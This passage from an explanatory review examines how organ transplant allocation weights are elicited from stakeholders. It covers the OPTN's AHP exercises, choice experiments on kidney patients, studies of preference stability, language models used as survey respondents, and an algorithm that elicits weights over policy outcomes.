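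The groups disagreed about several attributes. Staff of organ procurement organisations ranked prior living donors (candidates who once donated an organ) first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Some patients and hospital professionals strongly favoured urgency over survival and others strongly favoured survival, so their ratings averaged out to a moderate preference.

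Because hospital professionals outnumbered everyone else, Alcorn also calculated weights that count six groups equally. The table compares these with the lung committee's AHP results and with weights that researchers inferred from the policy in force at the time. "Biology" covers traits that make a suitable donor hard to find, such as blood type, height and antibodies against other people's tissue.

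| Attribute | Past policy | Lung committee | Public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Candidate age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Biology | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Prior living donor | none | 9% | 11% |
| Proximity and efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91 per cent, so at least one of them is probably wrong. Even so, the committee clearly gave urgency more weight relative to survival than the public did. If only those two attributes counted, the committee would have given urgency about 75 per cent of the weight, hospital professionals 56 per cent and the general public 36 per cent. Urgency's share in the lung score of the time was 67 per cent.

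The old lung score measured both attributes as expected survival over one year, one without a transplant and the other with one. Weighting them equally therefore ranks candidates by how much a transplant would add to their expected first-year survival. One respondent asked for exactly this measure and objected to having to choose between its two components.

The respondents were not a representative sample. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020), many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Only 17 per cent of the patient group, about ten people, were transplant candidates or their relatives. Staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample.

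### Weights inferred from past policy

The 81 per cent figure for proximity comes from Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. They looked for the weighted sum that best explained 6,466 ranked lists of candidates that the matching system had produced for adult donors in 2018. Their statistical model treats the first candidate on a list as a choice from the whole list, the second as a choice from everyone left, and so on.

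The fitted score put roughly nine in ten pairs of candidates in the same order as the policy. It could not match the policy exactly because the policy always ranked candidates in nearer zones first. For instance, the policy ranked a candidate with a lung score of 50 at 200 nautical miles above one with a score of 90 at 251 nautical miles, just outside the first zone, but the fitted score reverses that order. Stewart and colleagues also caution that the inferred priorities may not be the ones policymakers intended.

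To express importance as a percentage, the researchers multiplied each attribute's effect by its full range in the data. Distance ranged from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, further than lungs could normally travel. The same coefficients give very different percentages over shorter ranges.

| Greatest distance (nautical miles) | Proximity | Medical priority | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,415 | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
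| 1,000 | 48% | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| 500 | 32% | 35% | 18% | 15% |
| 250 | 19% | 42% | 22% | 17% |

Medical priority, which combines urgency and survival, outweighs proximity when the greatest distance is below about 550 nautical miles. The fitted score is the same in every row, so comparing 81 per cent with the public's 10 per cent greatly exaggerates the disagreement. An exchange rate avoids this problem because it does not depend on the range. In this score, 25 points of medical priority are worth 143 nautical miles. OPTN's *Lung Meeting Summary* (2020) lists exchange rates among the topics the committee discussed before repeating the exercise.

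### Kidneys, pancreases and livers

The kidney exercise, in early 2022, had eight attributes and therefore 28 pairs to compare. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports 431 responses, 65 per cent of them from hospital professionals and 10 per cent from patients. Respondents compared short descriptions of candidates, such as one who had waited 10 to 15 years or one who was extremely difficult to match. They ranked a medically urgent candidate, one who could no longer have dialysis, first and a very nearby candidate last.

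Larkin, too, gives results that count six groups equally. Only 1 per cent of respondents, about four people, were from the general public, so each of them had roughly 65 times as much influence on those results as a hospital professional. A few unusual answers could have changed the weights noticeably.

The pancreas exercise ran at the same time, and UNOS (2022), the non-profit contractor that then operated the OPTN, published reports on both. Groups differed over whether children or prior living donors should come first, but agreed on the attributes in the lower half of the ranking, according to OPTN's *Pancreas Meeting Summary* (2022). A policy scenario that drew on the AHP results gave children a weight of 20 per cent. According to OPTN's *Pancreas Committee Meeting Summary* (2022) for December, some commenters thought this was too high because children rarely need a pancreas transplant.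 But rarity is a weak reason for a low weight, because if few children are waiting, even a large weight will delay few adults.

An exercise on livers followed in 2023. Patients and caregivers set different priorities from hospital professionals, so the merged weights depended on how much each group's answers counted.

### Hearts

For hearts, the OPTN received 702 responses between January and March 2024. The table shows each group's weights and two averages. The OPTN published the average across groups as its adjusted result. The last column gives an average that counts every respondent equally, calculated from the published group figures.

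| Attribute | Patients and caregivers (138) | General public (66) | Hospital professionals (396) | Procurement staff (90) | Laboratory staff (12) | Average of groups | Average of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 37.5% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Paediatric status | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Prior living donor | 13.8% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
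| Hard to match | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Waiting time | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Proximity | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The OPTN describes its result as adjusted for the proportion of respondent types, but the adjusted figures equal a plain average of the five groups' weights. Each of the 12 laboratory staff therefore has 33 times as much influence as each of the 396 hospital professionals. This barely affects the result, because all five groups ranked the attributes in the same order and gave them similar weights. Counting every respondent equally would change no weight by more than 0.6 percentage points.

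Whoever defines the groups decides how much influence each kind of stakeholder has. Three of the five heart groups consist of professionals, who therefore hold 60 per cent of the influence, compared with 71 per cent if every respondent counts equally. Patients and caregivers hold 20 per cent either way, but they would have held a third if the OPTN had put all professionals in one group.

The heart committee had expected urgency and paediatric status to rank highest, but had not expected respondents to give so much weight to prior living donors. Members suggested that this was because many respondents were patients and caregivers who wanted to encourage donation. The figures do not support that explanation, because patients and caregivers made up only a fifth of respondents and gave prior living donors the same weight as hospital professionals did, 13.8 per cent.

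Many who commented on the results had similar doubts. Comments published by the OPTN include a suggestion to give prior living donors no more than 5 points. A network of paediatric heart hospitals pointed out that children can almost never donate an organ while alive, so they cannot earn this priority. A member of the OPTN's organ procurement committee wanted more weight on proximity. The national association of procurement organisations agreed with the general order of priorities but stressed that proximity remains important. It reported that the average donor case had lengthened from 37 hours in 2016 to 52 hours in 2024. At one regional meeting, some participants said the questions had been too unclear for a fair comparison.

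### Small panels of experts

Taherkhani and colleagues used AHP with ten specialists, mostly decision makers and policymakers in Iranian organ allocation. The panel narrowed 11 possible kidney allocation criteria to eight, then compared those. The researchers recorded each judgement as a range, such as 6 to 8 instead of exactly 7, to allow for uncertainty. The two sets of detailed comparisons passed the consistency check, with ratios of 0.02 and 0.06.

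The panel gave about a third of the weight to equity and two-thirds to utility, meaning the best use of kidneys. Among individual categories, medical urgency received the most weight (17.8 per cent), just ahead of a predicted survival of more than five years (17.3 per cent). Prior living donation received no weight, compared with 11 per cent in the US lung exercise and 14 per cent in the heart exercise. The experts had dropped it because Iran permits people to buy and sell kidneys, so they saw no need to reward donors with priority. They also dropped location because Iranian patients travel to the organ. Both decisions reflect local institutions as much as values, so another country could not simply adopt the weights.

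Taherkhani and colleagues then applied the weights to 484 patients and 124 donors in Tehran. The share of adult recipients with the best survival prospects rose from 36 to 54 per cent. However, the average wait for urgent patients rose from 0.9 to 1.1 years, even though urgency had the highest weight. The existing system put compatible urgent patients ahead of everyone else, whereas the new score allowed other attributes to outweigh urgency.

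*Ranking patients on the kidney transplant waiting list* (Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues, 2022) later compared this points score with a system of if-then rules. Experts found the rule-based system more acceptable. The researchers had designed that system themselves and tested it on only 30 patients, but the result suggests that even carefully derived weights may not reproduce how specialists rank patients.

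### What the ratings leave unstated

Like any weight, an importance rating depends on the range of values that the respondent has in mind. Someone who rates urgency as 8 times as important as proximity could be picturing a hospital across town or one across the country. The OPTN recognised this during the kidney exercise. Four days after it opened, staff changed the description of a very nearby candidate to explain that the other candidate was a very long flight away. Phrases such as "highly medically urgent" in the heart exercise also describe only one end of a range, so respondents have to imagine the other.

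Respondents also did not see how their ratings would affect patients' scores. If the OPTN used the heart weights unchanged and rated every attribute from 0 to 1, a child would receive the full 23.7 points for being a child, enough to outrank an otherwise identical adult whose urgency rating was 0.63 higher. Prior living donation would offset an urgency difference of 0.38. Nobody asked respondents whether they endorsed these trade-offs, though some might have.

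The lung exercise defined the survival attribute as surviving at least one year after a transplant, but some people did not answer on that basis. One respondent called it a false choice, since nobody has a lung transplant to gain a single year, and answered as if the question concerned two or three years. Others wrote that they would have voted differently on longer-term outcomes. The survival weight of 19 per cent therefore mixes views about at least two attributes.

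AHP also asks people to suppose that all else is equal. Anagnostides and colleagues object that this assumption is often clinically unsound because many attributes are correlated. The sickest patients may be less likely to survive surgery, and children may have more years to gain. A weighted sum can still be valid despite these correlations if people hold everything else constant, because each weight can then represent the importance of its own attribute. Respondents' comments suggest that many did not hold everything else constant. Several favoured children because they expected them to live longer. If the same people also gave weight to survival, they counted the same life years twice.

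People can also give similar weights for incompatible reasons. Some respondents in the lung exercise supported priority for prior living donors out of gratitude, and others supported it as an incentive. One calculated that if ten living donors add ten organs to a pool of 100, and one of them later needs a transplant, 109 other people still benefit instead of 100. Others thought that nobody should be able to earn priority by donating. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that with a fixed pool of patients the weight should be zero, and that only an effect on future donations could justify a positive weight. Importance ratings cannot establish whether that effect exists.

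Self-interest may also affect answers. Anagnostides and colleagues note that small rural transplant centres gain from sharing organs over longer distances, while urban centres lose. Staff at either can shift the result in their favour by choosing extreme ratings, and the consistency check will not detect this if they exaggerate consistently.

### Advice to a committee

The main argument for AHP is that it lets more people take part. Messick (2024) explains in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Hearts* that the OPTN requires specific expertise for clinical and operational discussions, and that parts of the community found it harder to contribute when earlier projects combined those discussions with debates about values. Comparing two kinds of candidate requires no knowledge of statistics, and anyone could do it on the OPTN's website. Alcorn reports in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation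 using AHP* that patients made up a larger share of respondents in the lung exercise than they usually do in public comment on policy proposals, and that the OPTN adjusted the exercise after each round.

OPTN's *Pancreas Committee Meeting Summary* for November 2022 records concerns that some groups were under-represented in the kidney and pancreas exercises. Some commenters on the lung project said that very ill patients had no real voice in it and that the OPTN needed to use simpler language.

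The committees treat the results as advice, so many of the method's flaws are less serious than they would be if the results were binding. Alcorn reminded the lung committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that members should read the comments alongside the ratings. Staff asked members to compare their own answers with the public's, and said they might also ask members to explain the benefits of the opposing view. The committee then took the exercise again before choosing which policies to simulate.

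A committee may also set the final weights using evidence that the respondents never had. For paediatric priority in lung allocation, the public exercise produced a weight of 22 per cent and the committee's earlier answers produced 26 per cent. Messick reports that the committee eventually chose 20 per cent because simulations of policies predicted that this weight would achieve the transplant rate it wanted for children and that a higher weight would add little. The committee thus based the weight on predicted outcomes, and Anagnostides and colleagues think stakeholders should have been asked to judge outcomes from the start.

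## Experiments that learn values from choices between recipients

AHP respondents compare attributes in the abstract. In a choice experiment, they instead read descriptions of two patients and choose which one should get the organ. The descriptions state how old or ill each patient is, so respondents don't have to guess what range of age or urgency the designers had in mind. Analysts then look for the values that best explain the choices.

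### From choices to scores

Most of these studies use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a positive score p. The chance that a respondent chooses patient i over patient j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three patients and 100 answers about each pair. Suppose 63 people choose patient a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is 1, the best-fitting scores for b and c are 0.57 and 0.40. These scores imply 64, 71 and 59 choices, which differ slightly from the real answers because only two scores can be adjusted to fit three results.

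The model is closely related to linear utility. If the logarithm of each patient's score is a weighted sum of their attributes, fitting the model produces a weight for each attribute.

A high score means that respondents choose a patient reliably, but they may not think the choice matters much. If 99 people in 100 would choose the slightly healthier of two otherwise identical patients, the healthier patient's score is 99 times the other's, even if everyone thinks the difference is minor.

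### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues applied the model to kidney exchange. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which attributes an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came first, with 80 answers in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour followed with 53 in favour, then general health with 44 and having dependants with 18.

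The researchers gave each of the top three attributes two values, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average. In the table, light drinkers had one drink per month before diagnosis and heavy drinkers had five per day, and "cancer" means skin cancer in remission.

| Patient | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
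| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler version, in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The published factors appear to be in the wrong rows, because they give the correct products only when reordered. After reordering, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. The resulting scores rank the profiles in the same order as the table and differ from its figures by less than 30 per cent, so a weighted sum describes the pooled choices fairly well.

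The exchange uses the scores only to break ties. A computer first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, and if several sets of transplants reach that number, it picks the set with the highest total score. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with type B each have a type A donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap donors with the type A patient, and the exchange picks the one with the higher score. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores favour a smaller set of transplants over a larger one, because no respondent had compared saving two patients with saving three, for example.

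In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. Every profile had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this change occurred in pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

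Freedman and colleagues replaced the original scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order of the profiles, and the results barely changed. The two sets of scores can rank pairs of patients differently. The original scores put a pair with the top and bottom profiles ahead of two patients with the second-best profile, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the evenly spaced scores put that pair behind, by 1.993 to 1.998. Such conflicts evidently had little effect on tie-breaking, but a composite allocation score, which trades attributes off for every organ, would depend much more on the exact numbers.

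Freedman and colleagues called the project a proof of concept and advised against using the scores in a real exchange. They first wanted doctors, patients and donors to take part, and the choices to include recipients of more than two possible ages.

### Keeping disagreement in the model

Fixed scores let the majority's preference decide every tie. Freedman's later method avoids this by drawing new weights at random for each patient and donor who joins the exchange. It assumes that people's weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the average weight on each attribute, how widely people differ, and whether people who weight one attribute heavily tend to weight another heavily too. In 50 simulated five-year runs, the method matched as many patients overall as fixed scores did. Each profile's chance of a match fell between its chances under equal treatment and under fixed scores.

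Freedman measured success by the chosen recipients' average rank, from 1 (best) to 8, under the randomly drawn weights. The median of this average was 3.24 with random weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with equal treatment. But the random-weights method chose recipients using those same weights, so it was almost bound to do best. A more convincing test would be to ask people which method they prefer once they know that random weights can treat identical patients differently.

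Another approach is to build a separate model of each stakeholder and combine the models by voting. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with 412 Food Rescue, the food charity in Kahng and colleagues' work on Borda voting. The aim was to balance equity against efficiency. Eight recipient organisations, six donors, six volunteers and three employees took part.

According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process made decisions procedurally fairer. Their confidence doesn't prove that the models were accurate, but a personal model gives a stakeholder something specific to accept or correct. Someone whose answers were pooled with others' can't tell whether the resulting scores reflect their views fairly.

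### Whether people have settled values

All these methods assume that people would give much the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that were repeated every time. The order of the patients and their attributes was shuffled so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs. Three of the pairs had an obvious answer and three were meant to divide people.

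In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half the questions. They gave their own usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when the answer was obvious, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time for the three divisive pairs. The lowest possible score on this measure is 50 per cent, and someone who scores 86 per cent will contradict herself about a quarter of the time if asked the same question twice. Only five of the 52 answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

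Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. At face value, one person's judgements in two sessions are only slightly more alike than the judgements of two different people.

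However, some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which should be more precise than models fitted to one session. The true gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is therefore probably wider than seven points.

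People do not seem to have wavered because they were rushing, since they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the divisive pairs). They wavered most when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, so a person who wavers in this way may still have stable weights. The wavering does make those weights harder to estimate, because close choices are the most informative about how someone trades one attribute for another.

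Changes in people's answers matter for surveys that use active learning, which picks each new question based on earlier answers so that people need to answer fewer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the technique's effectiveness depends on assumptions about people's preferences, and that researchers should first consider how much preferences and answers are likely to vary. Boerstler and colleagues argue that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that never check whether answers change over time. Their participants were few, mostly American, and had no personal stake, so doctors' or patients' answers might change more or less than theirs did.

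Most choice experiments also make people choose even when they would rather not. In an experiment from *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 people could choose one of two kidney patients or ask for a coin flip, while another 60 had to choose a patient. The first group asked for a coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30 per cent.

Those people do not seem to have been simply indifferent. If they were, splitting their coin flips evenly between the two patients should reproduce the results of the group that had to choose. In that group, the less popular patient in each pair received 17 per cent of the choices. In the group that could flip a coin, the figure is 23 per cent with the flips split evenly and 11 per cent with them discarded. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin flip would have chosen the less popular patient about 29 per cent of the time when forced. This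 suggests that they leaned towards the majority's choice, but apparently not strongly enough to want to decide between the patients on that basis.

Members of the public in Germany showed a similar reluctance in discussion. Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, held six focus groups in Hannover with 31 people, none of them transplant patients or transplant professionals. Every group wanted to help the most urgent patients and also to get the greatest benefit from each organ, but no group could agree on how to balance the two.

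When the researchers described hypothetical recipients, participants asked for more information, switched to criteria they had earlier called irrelevant, or declined to choose. Some participants with no experience of transplantation suggested deciding by dice or lottery. The only criteria the groups agreed to rule out were a patient's sex and finances.

Oedingen and colleagues recommend a choice experiment to measure the trade-off that their groups did not settle. Such an experiment would produce numbers because it requires people to choose, but it is less clear whether those people would stand by the numbers. However, a group can fail to agree even if each member has firm views, and individual weights can be averaged without a consensus.

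### Reasoning that weights cannot express

A person can also have firm views that no set of weights captures. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Many said that assigning weights to attributes was the closest description of how they decided, but they could only say which attributes mattered more, not give precise weights.

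Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds or otherwise adjusted an attribute before using it. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, while a linear utility function gives a second child the same weight as the first. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Attributes also interacted, as when two participants thought that children should count only if the children or the patient were young.

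One participant compared years of life gained first and looked at dependants only if the years were close. This sounds reasonable, but it can lead to choices that go round in a circle. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and consider three invented patients:

| | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Patient R | 10 | 2 |
| Patient S | 13 | 1 |
| Patient T | 16 | 0 |

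R and S would gain a similar number of years, so R is chosen over S for having an extra dependant. S is chosen over T for the same reason. But T would gain six more years than R, so T is chosen over R. No utility function, linear or not, can reproduce these choices, because giving each patient a number always produces a ranking without cycles.

Some participants were still working out what they thought. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should not count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients.

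Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weights with if-then rules that differ from person to person, and adding short interviews to surveys. Their evidence comes from 20 people who each discussed only three pairs of patients, and people's explanations may not match what drove their choices. A weighted sum fit the earlier kidney exchange survey well, but this doesn't count against their proposal, because that survey gave each attribute only two values and so could not have revealed a threshold.

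Fitted weights can also be misleading when the model behind them is badly specified. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of fairness between groups the public cares about. They recruited 85 people online and analysed answers from 75. Participants saw ten tables, each listing a donor and ten possible recipients. For each recipient, the table gave the surgeon's decision and a computer's prediction of whether the kidney would be accepted. Participants rated the fairness of the predictions from 1 to 7, overall and across age groups, sexes and races.

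The researchers assumed that each rating came from a weighted sum of six statistical measures of fairness. Accuracy equality, which requires predictions to be right equally often for each group, had the most weight, at 0.45 for age, 0.48 for sex and 0.38 for race. Equal opportunity requires that, among patients whom surgeons did accept for the kidney, the computer predicted acceptance equally often for each group. It had almost no weight, because participants considered the predictions fair overall even though they did badly on this measure for age and sex.

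Participants may not have been able to see the problem, since a table could include as few as one patient who had received the kidney. The list of measures is also flawed. The sixth is the share of accepted patients whom the computer had predicted surgeons would reject, which is 100 per cent minus the share that equal opportunity compares. Equal weights on the two measures cancel out, so it is hard to tell from the ratings how much people care about either. The fitting procedure also did not converge properly when it started from equal weights. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks is fair.

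### Language models as respondents

Surveys are slow and people waver, so planners might be tempted to ask a language model instead. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same kidney questions that people had answered in earlier studies, including those of Freedman and colleagues and Boerstler and colleagues. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced by newer ones that may answer differently.

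The models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often chose against the majority when people disagreed. On the eight profiles from the kidney exchange study, people generally put age ahead of drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single attribute regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer. Some models even favoured patients with fewer dependants.

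The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 questions, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority choice. When each model answered the same questions 60 times, the share ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair, because one person asked 60 times would also vary less than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably consult a single model repeatedly, so the relevant test is whether its answers match the spread of opinion among people. Either way, repeated answers from one of these models cannot replace a survey of many stakeholders.

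Offering a coin flip made little difference. The models rarely chose it or the options the researchers tried in its place, such as "I need more information". Claude 3.5 Haiku expressed indecision more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested how well they predicted ten further choices from each person. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 per cent. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well, at 78 per cent.

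When the training data included coin flips, the fine-tuned models learned to give coin-flip answers, but mostly to the wrong questions. More than 60 per cent of these answers were to questions on which the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had been undecided.

### From one choice to years of allocation

Respondents choose which of two patients should get a single organ, but an allocation policy applies the same priorities thousands of times. Suppose 80 younger and 120 older patients need a heart this year, and 100 hearts are available. If a respondent always chooses the younger patient, a policy built on her answers would give hearts to all 80 younger patients and only 20 of the older ones. But she might prefer to give, say, 56 hearts to the younger patients and 44 to the older ones, so that their chances were 70 and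 37 per cent. She could prefer either allocation and still choose the younger patient in every pair, because no pair shows her a group's overall chances.

Asking more questions of the same kind would not settle the matter, which is one reason Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions concern means rather than ends. Respondents in the kidney exchange study did not say whether they would accept a system that matched some patients nearly twice as often as others. They also did not know that the burden would fall mainly on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the patient descriptions did not mention blood type.

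The effects of a policy also build up over time. One participant in the German focus groups pointed out that low-priority patients get sicker while they wait, so their chances of success are worse by the time they get an offer. A respondent in a choice experiment never sees a patient again after passing them over, but in a real system that patient is still on the list when the next organ arrives, perhaps in more urgent need and less likely to survive the operation.

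## A study that asked about the outcomes of whole policies

### Ends and means

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the long-run results of whole allocation policies instead of choosing between patients. The idea of separating ends from means comes from *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015), which applied it to kidney exchange. Exchanges typically plan swaps using only the patients and donors currently in the pool, although new pairs keep arriving, others leave, and many planned transplants never take place. It may be better to hold back an easily matched donor for a patient who arrives next month. Most people can't judge whether it is, but a computer can estimate it from past data. *Better Matching Markets via Data and Optimization*, the abstract of a talk on this work, describes how people supply a high-level objective, such as making transplanted kidneys last longer,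 and the computer learns how to match.

In that work, the objective was an input. Zilberstein and colleagues apply the same distinction to elicitation, using people's answers to determine the objective. They argue against asking about patients or attributes because the answers mix values with forecasts. For example, two surgeons who both want to save as many life years as possible might weight proximity differently because they disagree about how much a long journey damages a heart. Stating the results in the question avoids this problem.

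However, people may also care how a policy chooses patients, apart from its results. Suppose two policies have identical results, but one gives wealthier candidates extra points because they tend to live longer after surgery. An objective based only on results ranks them equally. Participants in the German focus groups agreed that a patient's finances should not count, but they cannot express that view by answering a question about results. The same problem arises with rewards for past conduct, since some people favour priority for prior living donors out of gratitude rather than to improve results.

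Planners can partly answer this objection by forbidding the computer to use certain attributes and letting it search among the remaining rules. Somebody then has to decide which attributes to forbid. That is a value judgement about means, so planners cannot get it from a questionnaire about ends.

### The six goals

The table defines the six goals that Zilberstein and colleagues chose and gives the range of each. The ranges come from their instructions to language models in a later test, and the example question in their paper fits the same ranges.

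| Goal | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | Extra years a recipient should live compared with staying on the list, averaged over donor hearts | 5 to 22 years |
| Survival on the list | Share of candidates without a transplant who are alive a year after listing | 50% to 100% |
| Transplant rate | Share of candidates who receive a heart within a year of listing | 40% to 100% |
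| Rate for disadvantaged communities | Share of candidates from distressed communities who receive a heart | 20% to 80% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | Share who receive a heart among candidates with blood type O or antibodies against more than half of donors | 20% to 80% |
| Distance | Average miles a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles |

The researchers rescaled each goal from 0 to 1 and reversed distance, so that a higher score is always better.

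Survival on the list leaves out everyone who receives a transplant, so it can stay the same while the number of deaths changes. If 40 of 100 candidates go without a heart and 8 of them die, the survival rate on the list is 80 per cent. If only 20 go without and 4 die, the rate is still 80 per cent, but half as many people have died.

Distance arguably matters only because it affects other outcomes. A heart survives for less than four hours outside the body, and a longer journey raises the risk that the transplant fails or that nobody can use the heart. Failed transplants already reduce the life years gained, so a respondent who gives weight to distance for that reason counts the same harm twice. The two rates for disadvantaged groups measure how many people in each group receive a heart, but not how far the group lags behind everyone else, so a policy can score better on both while the gap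 widens.

### Why the utilities are linear

The algorithm assumes that each person's utility is linear. To justify this, Zilberstein and colleagues prove a theorem about the more general class of utilities that never fall when a score rises. For this class, the information needed to find the outcome with the highest total utility can grow exponentially with the number of goals, even with only two people.

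In the proof, each of two people has a list of acceptable combinations, and each combination requires a high score on half of the goals. A person's utility is 1 if an outcome satisfies a combination on their list and 0 otherwise. The best outcome satisfies a combination that appears on both lists, if there is one. In the worst case, finding that outcome takes about as much communication as sending an entire list. There are 20 possible combinations with six goals, 252 with ten and 184,756 with twenty.

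The theorem is therefore a weak argument for linear utility when there are only six goals. It also doesn't rule out utilities that are more flexible than a weighted sum but far simpler than the ones in the proof. For example, a model could let the value of each goal change slope once, at a fixed score. That would take 12 weights instead of six and perhaps twice as many questions, but few respondents would answer 80 questions.

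Linear utility cannot represent a threshold, such as a minimum for survival on the waiting list. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed applied thresholds to patients, and others may well apply them to policy outcomes. Linear utility also cannot represent extra concern for the worst off. If a respondent gives the two disadvantaged groups equal weight, transplant rates of 20 and 60 per cent score the same as 40 and 40, but someone most concerned about the group that is furthest behind would prefer 40 and 40.

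### How the algorithm finds the weights

At the start, any six weights that add up to 1 are possible. Each question presents two outcome profiles, and the respondent picks one or answers "too close to call". If she picks the first profile, the algorithm discards every set of weights that would have favoured the second by more than a small margin for error.

With two goals, the first weight would determine the second, so only one number between 0 and 1 would be unknown. If a question's options would tie at a weight of 0.5, the answer rules out half of that range. Five questions that each halve the remaining range would narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

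With six goals, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region. The algorithm finds a central point, the one that maximizes the product of its distances from the boundaries. It then constructs two profiles that would be equally good for someone with the weights at that point. The profiles differ along the region's longest direction, because the weights are least certain there.

The paper's example question shows this balance. Survival on the waiting list is 13.8 points higher under option B, which also gives 0.7 more life years per donor. Option A has a higher transplant rate, by 1.9 points overall and 5.5 points for disadvantaged communities. A calculation from the published figures shows that the options tie for someone who puts about 32 per cent of the weight on disadvantaged communities, 29 per cent on the transplant rate, 14 per cent on life years and 10 per cent on survival. A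 respondent who chooses B probably puts more than 10 per cent on survival, and the algorithm moves its central point accordingly.

This phase lasts at most 30 questions. It usually narrows the weights quickly, but it can stall before reaching the desired accuracy, and no theorem limits how many questions it might need.

The second phase, called sieving, does have such a limit. It searches for a person's favourite profile because finding it reveals their weights. If the squares of the person's weights sum to 1, and the squares of the scores in each profile also sum to 1, the favourite is the profile whose scores equal the weights. The algorithm begins with millions of profiles, spaced so closely that every possible favourite has one nearby, and discards those that the first phase ruled out. It then draws a small random sample from the rest and asks enough questions to rank the sample.

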